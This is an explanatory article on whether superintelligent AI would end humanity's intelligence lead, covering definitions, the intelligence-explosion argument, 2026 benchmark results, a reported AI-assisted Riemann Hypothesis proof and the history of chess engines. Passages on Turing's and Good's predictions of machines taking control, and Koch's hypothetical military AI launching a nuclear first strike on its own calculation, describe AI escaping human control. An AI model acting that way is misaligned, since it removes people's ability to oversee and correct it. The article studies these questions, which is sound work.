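# Would superintelligent machines end the human advantage in intelligence?

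## The human advantage and what would count as reversing it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system, or a group of systems, greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good argued in the 1950s and 1960s that people could build machines more intelligent than themselves, and that the machines' lead would then grow. Some companies now openly aim to build superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, works only on this goal, and Meta opened a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Whether their success would end the human advantage in intelligence depends on what that advantage consists of, and on which people are compared with which machines.

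### Brains, language and institutions

People owe their dominant position on Earth to their brains rather than strong muscles or sharp teeth, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book. He used "intelligence" broadly, to include creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book learning.

Part of the human advantage is the range of things a single brain can learn. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch lists what an ordinary person can do: drive a car, ski down a mountain, talk about almost any subject (often in two or more languages), play various games, sit on a jury, and plan for a retirement decades away. None of these is remarkable alone, but one brain's ability to learn all of them is hard to reproduce.

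Language then lets people pass on what they have learned, and writing preserves it for later generations. A student can learn in a term what took mathematicians centuries to find. Institutions filter this knowledge and add to it. Bostrom's examples of what raises humanity's collective intelligence include scientific journals, anonymous peer review, the patent system, and norms such as the one against personal attacks in scientific debate.

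Much of the advantage therefore belongs to groups, which can do work that no individual, however gifted, could do alone. For example, Bostrom (1998) reported in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that a new chip took about 400 engineers and that a modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion.

Groups also have weaknesses that individuals lack. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, one person thinking at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching for it would find it only a little sooner. The guide adds that companies and governments tend to move slowly relative to the people in them. A shop assistant can stop a thief at once, but the company's managers would have decided how to handle theft months or years earlier, when they set up the procedures.

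People disagree about how much extra thinking extra people supply. In the discussion beneath the guide, one reader reported comparing four lists of significant advances and finding that the number of advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The reader guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about the same factor, which would mean the total number of advances hardly changed. Other readers answered that scientists make the easy discoveries first. One, who worked on the material graphene, said its discoverers won a Nobel Prize for a fairly simple experiment, whereas a publishable result a few years later required a stack of flawless atomic layers that was extremely hard to make. The counts were unpublished and depend heavily on what a list-maker calls significant, so they provide little evidence about the size of the effect. Still, neither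 side thought that doubling the number of scientists doubles scientific output, and the same caution applies to estimating what more machines would add.

Every child starts without humanity's pooled knowledge and needs decades of schooling to reach the limit of what is known in a field. Bostrom points out that people could easily copy an artificial mind and each copy could begin with everything its predecessors had learned.

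### Superintelligence, AGI and where each definition sets the bar

The earliest definition still in regular use comes from Good (1965), whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* describes a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) defines its subject as intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains. In a lecture, Wilks (2019) quotes Bostrom's definition, notes that Bostrom concedes it is vague, and explains that it has to be broad because computers have long outdone people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess.

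Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", his term for superintelligence, if it exceeds that person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. A system could therefore count as "AI" for Chalmers but fall short of AGI as defined here, which requires matching skilled humans. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, a reference entry for AI researchers, grades performance separately in each domain, from subhuman through par-human and two superhuman levels to optimal, where no better performance is possible. The optimal grade covers games such as noughts and crosses, where even a superintelligence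 couldn't beat a careful child because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw.

| Term | Whom the machine must beat or match | By how much | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" (Chalmers) | an average human | equal or better | general intelligence |
| AGI (as used here) | skilled humans | equal | most cognitive tasks |
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | any person, however clever | far better | all intellectual activities |
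| Superintelligence (Bostrom's 2014 book) | the best current human minds | greatly better | many very general domains |
| Superintelligence (Yudkowsky) | all humans | significantly better, or optimal | all cognitive domains |
| "AI++" (Chalmers) | the most intelligent human | as that human exceeds a mouse | general intelligence |

All of these definitions compare a machine with individual people. In 1998, Bostrom said that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. He argued that although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a live conversation.

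His 2014 book describes three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Koch's example in Scientific American is a machine that arrives at general relativity within an hour of starting to think about spacetime. Einstein needed a decade, so the machine would be working nearly 90,000 times faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance in many general domains far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. Koch suggests a team of Einsteins, though a small team might not qualify if the scientific community counts as an existing thinking system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people do work that is beyond other animals.

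According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom holds that the forms of superintelligence suit different tasks, with the collective form strongest on work that divides into parallel parts, but that any of them could eventually build the others. Chalmers, however, stipulates that a system that only runs faster has not become more intelligent, and he treats a "speed explosion" as a separate possibility.

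### Three balances

"Reversing the human advantage" can refer to at least three balances, which are often confused. The balance of ability compares the best machine with the best people, task by task. The balance of total thinking compares the combined cognitive work of all machines with that of all people. The balance of control is about whether human or machine decisions determine what happens.

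The comparison is made task by task because a single score would hide uneven abilities. Chalmers notes that many researchers deny there is any single property worth calling intelligence, and that abilities which go together in people need not go together in machines. A machine may be far better than any person at one kind of problem and worse than a schoolchild at another.

Chess shows that machines can surpass people at one task without doing much of the world's thinking or gaining control. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion in 1997, and no human player can now beat the strongest programs under normal time limits. Yet these programs contribute almost nothing to the world's thinking about medicine, law or engineering, and they control nothing. People decide when a program runs, whom it plays and whether to switch it off.

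People could also lose their most important decision to a machine with little or no general ability. Koch, in Scientific American, imagines a narrow military AI, connected to nuclear missiles, that launches a first strike because it calculates that waiting would kill more people on its own side. Machines could also come to do more of the total thinking than people without any machine outperforming the best people, if enough merely competent copies ran at once.

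Sources also differ in whether they compare machines with individual people or with humanity as a whole. Good compares a machine's ability with that of "any man however clever". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as ending in systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". This is a much higher bar, because it includes the journals, laboratories and division of labour that let people achieve together what none could achieve alone.

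### The original claim, premise by premise

Turing (1951) questioned the common belief that a machine cannot think for you in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He proposed a machine that would learn from experience, taught by a schoolmaster who knew nothing about its inner workings, and he expected it to make mistakes, as people do. He then assumed for the sake of argument that such machines were possible and considered the consequences. He expected intellectuals to oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but he thought they would probably be wrong to worry, because they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines.

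Turing then predicted that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could converse to sharpen one another's wits. He concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a country that has banned its machines for fear that they would supplant people. On this account, machines would have the same resources that make up the human pool, language and accumulated knowledge, without the losses that each human death brings. Turing gave little argument for the step from superior thinking to control.

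Good (1962) supplied the mechanism in an essay for *The Scientist Speculates*. He reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with that of a baby for many times the cost, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. By 1965 he was arguing more briefly that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses people at all such activities could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as clever as a person when the usual method of making human brains is cheaper. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* quotes Good's reply that for perhaps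 double the cost of an ordinary intellect, the machine could be ultraintelligent.

Put together, Turing's and Good's reasoning comes to five premises and a conclusion:

1. People will build a machine that matches the human intellect. (Balance of ability.)
2. Soon afterwards there will be a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, the design of machines included. (Balance of ability.)
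3. That machine will design a better one, which will design a better one again, with gains that do not peter out. (Balance of ability in the one task of AI research, and balance of total thinking, because research is group work.)
4. The thinking of all these machines together will leave that of humanity far behind. (Balance of total thinking.)
5. Machines so far ahead will come to make the decisions. (Balance of control.)

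So the human advantage ends, in all three senses.

Recursive self-improvement, the loop in the middle of the list, is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is how long that transition takes. Estimates vary enormously. Bostrom sketched a scenario in 2009 that lasted weeks or even hours, while Chalmers allowed decades for each step, though he thought years a reasonable guess.

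Chalmers also worked out what each stage needs. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so he argues that engineers, who have foresight, should be able to reach human-level AI faster. To go beyond human level, he relies on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, since people can usually improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Copying a human brain in software may not, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain.

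The self-improving loop depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He grants that this is the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising place to attack it. If a 10% gain in one generation yields only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence keeps increasing, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%, far short of superintelligence.

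Good compares the machine with "any man", but it takes a team to design an advanced machine, so the total amount of thinking matters as well as individual ability. If a new chip takes 400 engineers, a machine that outperforms each of them individually may still need many copies of itself, or much greater speed, before it outperforms the whole team.

On control, Chalmers offers a way to state exactly what the last premise adds. He distinguishes G, a self-amplifying ability that might be programming skill, from H, an ability people care about. An explosion in G brings an explosion in H only if the two are suitably correlated. His examples of H include the abilities to do science, be happy and take over the world, and he treats whether each correlates with G as a substantive question.

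### Why it matters that someone has to build it

Chalmers qualifies his premises with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems: a disaster such as nuclear war, a lack of inclination, or active prevention. He is therefore defending a conditional claim about what follows if people who can build such machines decide to commit the necessary engineers and money.

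The decision to build superintelligent machines comes early. Good expected that after the first ultraintelligent machine, machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles. Chalmers adds that this cycle of machines improving machines could in principle start below human level, with any system able to improve itself sufficiently, although he doubts that such systems are easy to find. In that case, people would have chosen to build a modest self-improving program and might never have faced a separate choice about superintelligence.

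Good at first thought that people should build an ultraintelligent machine, and he opens his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. In the paper's best-known sentence, he calls that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that quotations usually drop this condition. Good therefore left open whether people would stay in control, which Turing had not.

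Good later changed his mind. In 1998 he wrote a biographical note for an award but never read it aloud. Barrat got the note from Good's assistant after Good's death. In it Good wrote, in the third person, that he suspected "survival" should now read "extinction", and that people could not stop the machines from taking over because of international competition. On that view, if one country refused to build the machine, a rival would build it anyway.

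## How machines compare with people in late 2026

Turing and Good expected machines first to match individual people and then to pass them. Evidence on whether they had done so changed quickly during 2026. By late November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google had released Gemini 4 Neon. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that early users liked Neon. A week earlier, he had reported that Neon scored 61 on the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, one point behind Astra and four behind Fable. The index ranks models against one another, so it doesn't show how any of them compares with people.

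Comparing machines with people requires a task that both have attempted, and the evidence about people is often weaker. Some tests compare machines with members of the public, and others with paid specialists. The most publicised result of the year, a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1859, did not come from a test.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of original math problems that the research institute Epoch AI gathered from mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems, each with a definite answer that a program can check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier and then solved the one remaining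 problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The comparison with people is indirect. Specialists wrote the problems, and few mathematicians could solve research problems far outside their own field, so a near-perfect score is closer to matching a panel of specialists than a single specialist. But the program checks only the final answer, so the score doesn't measure whether a model can write a proof, explain an idea or choose a question worth asking.

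### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis is about how prime numbers are distributed. Primes become rarer further along the number line, and mathematicians can predict how common they should be on average. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates explains that the hypothesis implies the actual distribution never strays too far from that prediction. He adds that hundreds of published results begin by assuming the hypothesis is true.

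Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis is about the zeta function. For any number *s* greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to every complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that he had worked with the model for about six weeks. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language for mathematical arguments, and a small part of it, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Programmers have written versions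 of the kernel in several languages because, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another.

A proof that passes such a check can still mislead if the code states the wrong theorem. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, raised this possibility on the day of the announcement, although he was already "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct. His comments appear in *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, an Off the Kuff blog post that reprints a news report.

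The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which certifies that both the statement and the proof are correct. Experts had already examined Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several independent checkers accepted an exported copy of the proof. Because that copy was inert, malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with the checkers.

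Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to check the proof and published a log of the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's official kernel was still checking the exported proof when he last updated the log, on the evening of 20 November, but the joint statement lists it among the checkers that had finished by the following afternoon. His use of Claude Code matters little, because the verdicts came from conventional software and other people reproduced the same exported proof. Sutherland also notes that the "generalised" hypothesis in the code covers only one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

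Formal recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two more years, and general acceptance among mathematicians.

Understanding has also lagged behind checking. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that Alpöge's note read as if an insane person had written it and that only the Lean code made the claim worth taking seriously. Alpöge wrote that the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages but later said this was a joke. The true figure was about 60,000, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

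Much of that length was unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version with about 76,000 lines of code and a more readable one with about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the compact version and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He has also set out the central argument in 15 steps, which connect the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, objects from other parts of number theory. Two other projects have produced expositions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the writing, and nobody has completed an independent human review, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

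What the proof shows about how machines compare with people depends on how much of it was Claude's work. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he also said he had steered the research towards a promising approach. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, and Quanta Magazine judged that this result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to need its human guide.

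A person working without AI may also have been close to a proof. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft on the same day, after almost 12 years of work. Brian Conrad of Stanford called the draft credible and without major gaps. Conrad is not a neutral judge, because he supervised Masullo's doctorate and was angry with Alpöge for releasing a proof without fully understanding it. If Masullo's argument holds, he reached the result at about the same time as a human–machine pair that had worked on it for weeks.

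Yates thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest mental endeavour. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede disagree. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight. Their definition doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, but it separates finding a valid argument from showing others why it works, two abilities that mathematicians used to exercise together. Claude's contribution is much better evidence of the first ability than of the second.

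Other results from 2026 suggest that machines can do a large share of such work without a guide like Alpöge. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The solution reportedly took 10,000 AI agents and cost $15 million. In October, OpenAI released hundreds more papers without naming any human authors. One of them proved a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis, and human experts have since worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

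Few people expected progress this fast. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Both forecasts appear in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

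### Unfamiliar puzzles

A model that excels at mathematics might owe part of its success to the large amount of mathematics in its training data. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is designed to remove this advantage. It consists of small, turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the aim and the rules, and then plan. Models are compared with people who attempted the games during development, and people can solve all of the games. Scores depend partly on how efficiently a player acts compared with people, so a model loses marks if it takes many unnecessary actions to reach a solution.

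The best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra received two scores on 3 September, 62.7% and 99.9% (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes each game state to the model and carries out its moves. A game can last many turns, and a model can consult only a limited amount of text at once, so something has to determine which earlier observations remain available. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every company's model the same way. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which let Astra use context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

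The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and ARC Prize uses it this way. It is less clear which score to use when comparing Astra with people. People bring their own memory to the test, so it may be fair to let a machine use the memory system its makers built for it. If so, Astra has roughly matched people at these games, but the games are short, with fixed rules and a definite end. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

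### Long tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model may take much more or less time.

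METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. The curve gives the odds of success as (*H*/*t*)^*k*, where *H* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the length of the task, and *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the odds are 1 to 1, a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which requires a shorter task.

METR's first reading for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two figures imply that *k* is about 0.58, so the odds fall by a third each time the task doubles in length. The rest of the curve follows:

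| Length of task for a skilled person | Estimated chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

An employer who can easily check the work and try again might care about the 50% figure, but one who needs the job done properly the first time would care more about the 80% figure, or a stricter one. The same model therefore seems able to take on half a day's work by the 50% figure and half an hour's by the 80% figure.

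Time horizons have grown quickly. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. It also estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while later estimates by others are closer to four months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR estimated "at least" 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

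METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that models at that level usually fail. Those failures are needed to locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Without them, a model with a true horizon of 20 hours could be hard to distinguish from one with a true horizon of 60. The first estimate for Opus 4.5 already had a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Statistical choices also affect the estimates, and a correction in March 2026 lowered those for recent models by up to 20%.

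A horizon also depends on which people were timed. The people METR timed were skilled but generally new to the particular project. Someone who has maintained the same software for years might do the job several times faster. Most of the tasks also have a clear goal and automatic scoring, which many jobs lack.

### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI systems on work that is closer to ordinary employment. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. The freelancers took nearly 29 hours per project on average. Human evaluators compared each AI system's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

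The best system in October 2025 produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. That result predates all the models that led the field in late 2026, and scores on other tests rose from almost nothing to near the maximum within months, so it is a baseline rather than a current measurement. The index remains useful because its projects require a system, like a freelancer, to open unusual files, interpret a vague brief, notice visual mistakes and deliver a complete product, and one serious fault can make the whole project worthless to the client.

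The index leaves out much of paid work, such as managing people or keeping a client for years, so even a high score would not show that AI can do these things. In November 2026, Mowshowitz said that AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. He follows new models closely, so this suggests that no model could do all remote work yet.

### Where people still lead

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks the remaining human lead has little to do with intelligence. In a post on 22 November 2026, he wrote that what still prevents models from greatly surpassing humanity in every field is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". By plumbing he seems to mean the infrastructure that connects a model to the tools and information it needs. He called the Riemann Hypothesis perhaps the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever devised. He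 argued that AI research is much less demanding, so models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate it. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes the post at length. On 23 November, Wang added that "this path is not inevitable", as *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports.

Wang's argument assumes that a machine that can do what people find hardest can also do what they find easier. Chalmers's point about uneven abilities calls this assumption into question. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof extends little beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. If so, a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Lean can check a proof no matter how the model found it, but wedding planners have no equivalent tool.

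The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman raised a deeper objection in October, before Wang's post and the November proof. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) argues that proving theorems is only part of mathematics and that its creative core is discovering new concepts. He contrasts Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula of the usual kind can solve fifth-degree equations, with Évariste Galois, whose theory explained why and transformed algebra. Training rewards a model for doing better at an objective that people have set, and Klainerman asks what objective could have led anyone to discover calculus or evolution. The texts that models learn from also record ideas only after someone has put them into words, without the thinking that first produced them.

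The Riemann proof gives some reason to doubt this view. In March, Tao said that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Rubinstein's account of the proof describes a surprising connection. But Alpöge chose the direction of the research, and the exposition is unfinished, so nobody can yet say whether Claude supplied the kind of idea Klainerman has in mind. Klainerman's argument about training is also inconclusive, because people discovered calculus even though evolution selected human brains only for survival and reproduction.

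Evidence from 2026 on particular human strengths is uneven:

- **Learning on the job.** People pick up a workplace's habits, history and unwritten rules over months. Wang's "know-how" concedes that models still lack much of this. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also show how much depends on the way a system retains recent experience: the same model gained 37 points from a change in the software around it. This suggests that engineers can narrow the gap without building a more intelligent model, but a game is much shorter than a job, and METR's tasks hardly test the advantage of long experience.

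- **Judgement without a clear score.** Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests judgement about which AI safety research is worth doing. Once the testers remove a shortcut, newer models do worse than older ones, and some fall below chance, according to Mowshowitz. He points out that the models may simply hold a different research philosophy from the people who wrote the answers. Below-chance scores fit that explanation quite well, since a model with no judgement at all should score at about chance. Mowshowitz also considers AI "remarkably bad" at writing. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, an opinion piece, argues that deciding which results matter will become the scarce skill in mathematics as machines produce more proofs than anyone can read.

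- **Reliability.** The gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons is the clearest measurement. A smaller example comes from an experiment in which five models each wrote all the messages to some of the matches on a set of dating profiles. One of them, Grok, repeated itself word for word in 5.5% of its messages and drew five of the eight questions about whether the writer was a bot. People make mistakes too, so a fair test would compare error rates on the same work, and METR's horizons do not supply a human error rate.

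- **Physical work.** All the tests above take place on a computer, so they provide no direct evidence about nursing, plumbing or laboratory work. Klainerman argues that cameras and mechanical limbs do not give a machine the bodily experience, such as hunger and fear, that shapes human thought. That may matter for art or for understanding people, but a robot would not need to feel hunger to fit a pipe. The stronger reason to expect people to keep a lead is practical: a model has to act through hardware, and experiments take time however fast the model thinks. Wang includes experimentation in his own list of gaps.

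### Why "smarter than humans" is hard to date

Each of these results could support a different date for when machines overtook people. If the test is solving famous problems in mathematics, the date might be September or November 2026, depending on how much credit goes to the human partner. On unfamiliar games, Astra came close to the human standard in September with OpenAI's memory features but fell well short without them. By late 2025, Opus 4.5 could complete half-day programming tasks 50% of the time, but it was far from completing them 80% of the time.

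Superintelligence is even harder to date, because its definitions cover so many tasks. The date depends on when machines acquire the last important ability. By the time a system matches people at its weakest tasks, it may have been far ahead of them at mathematics and programming for years. In that case, there would be no period when machines were simply "about as intelligent as people", although forecasts and definitions of AGI often describe one.

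Tests are also weakest where they would be most useful. At the top of the range, FrontierMath's hardest tier and METR's tasks are now too easy for the best models, so these tests can no longer show how far ahead those models are. At the other end, few tests of abilities such as judgement and learning over many months have a convincing human baseline.

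## Fields where machines have already passed people

Board games provide a long record of machines and people attempting the same task, which most of the tests of 2026 lack. The record runs from when computers played like novices to long after they overtook the champions, and it includes what people could still contribute as the machines improved.

### How long machines took

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the gap between two players' ratings. A player rated *d* points below an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the available points, so a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. Beginners are rated about 800. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in 2014.

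AI Impacts, a research project that collects data on the history of AI, estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to cross the range of human performance. According to its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program reached a rating of about 800 in 1957, and Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 in 2006, above any human rating before or since. The 1957 date is shaky because it comes from a graph in a book that gives no source. The 2006 date is firmer. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same Swedish list of computer ratings and puts the crossing in 2005. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 doesn't settle the date, because winning one short match doesn't prove a higher rating.

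Chess programs overtook people gradually. Rybka was rated 51 points above Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated human, which meant it could expect to score about 57% in a match against him. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, and Magnus Carlsen at his peak could have expected to score about 2% against it. Programs gained roughly 43 points a year before passing the human record and 47 a year afterward. These figures treat computer and human ratings as a single scale, which is only approximately right, but they show no slowdown at the human level.

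AI Impacts made similar estimates for other tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) measures from 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television, to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of cancer. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) measures from before 1987 to 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. AI Impacts (2020) also covers the video game StarCraft, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) covers naming objects in photographs.

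| Task | Part of the human range | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to beyond the best player | 1957–2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | beginner to roughly the best player | about 1956–1994 | about 38 |
| Go | beginner to beyond the best player | before 1987–2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner to high professional | not given here | about 20 |
| Naming objects in photographs | untrained to trained person | not given here | 3 |

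The time programs take to go from beginner to expert level varies partly because people differ more in some skills than in others. By the Elo formula, Carlsen is about a 160,000 to 1 favorite against a beginner, so chess programs had a very wide range to cross. People differ less at recognizing images, since almost everyone can name what is in a photograph and training adds comparatively little. Most of the wait in image recognition came before programs could match an untrained person, which took over 14 years.

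The other main factor is whether anyone had a method that worked. Chess programs searched through possible moves and replies, and they got stronger year after year as faster computers and better search let them look further ahead. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* used fast games between versions of one program, Stockfish, and attributes 30–50% of a decade's progress to computing power and the rest to better algorithms.

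Go has far too many possible positions for that approach. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) recounts how programs moved from hand-written knowledge to Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising lines of play and reached a milestone around 2006. Neural networks then brought the breakthrough of 2016, and progress after that was extremely fast. The version of AlphaGo that DeepMind revealed in October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May. That is a gap of about 363 Elo points, which chess programs had typically needed eight years to gain.

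The table is therefore a poor guide to how long the next crossing will take. Researchers spent much of the time in Go looking for a method, and a system that already has one may improve much faster, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 did during 2026. The start dates are also uncertain because early programs often went unrated. A related problem arose in *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an attempt to extend these measurements. Testers compare some programs only with experts, so there is no record of when those programs passed an average person.

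### Chess with and without a human partner

In December 1995, people were still better than computers at chess. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computers Move Closer To Checkmating Humans* covered the Harvard Cup, in which six leading American players faced six programs. Computers had already won individual games against grandmasters, but human players kept the advantage when they had enough time to think.

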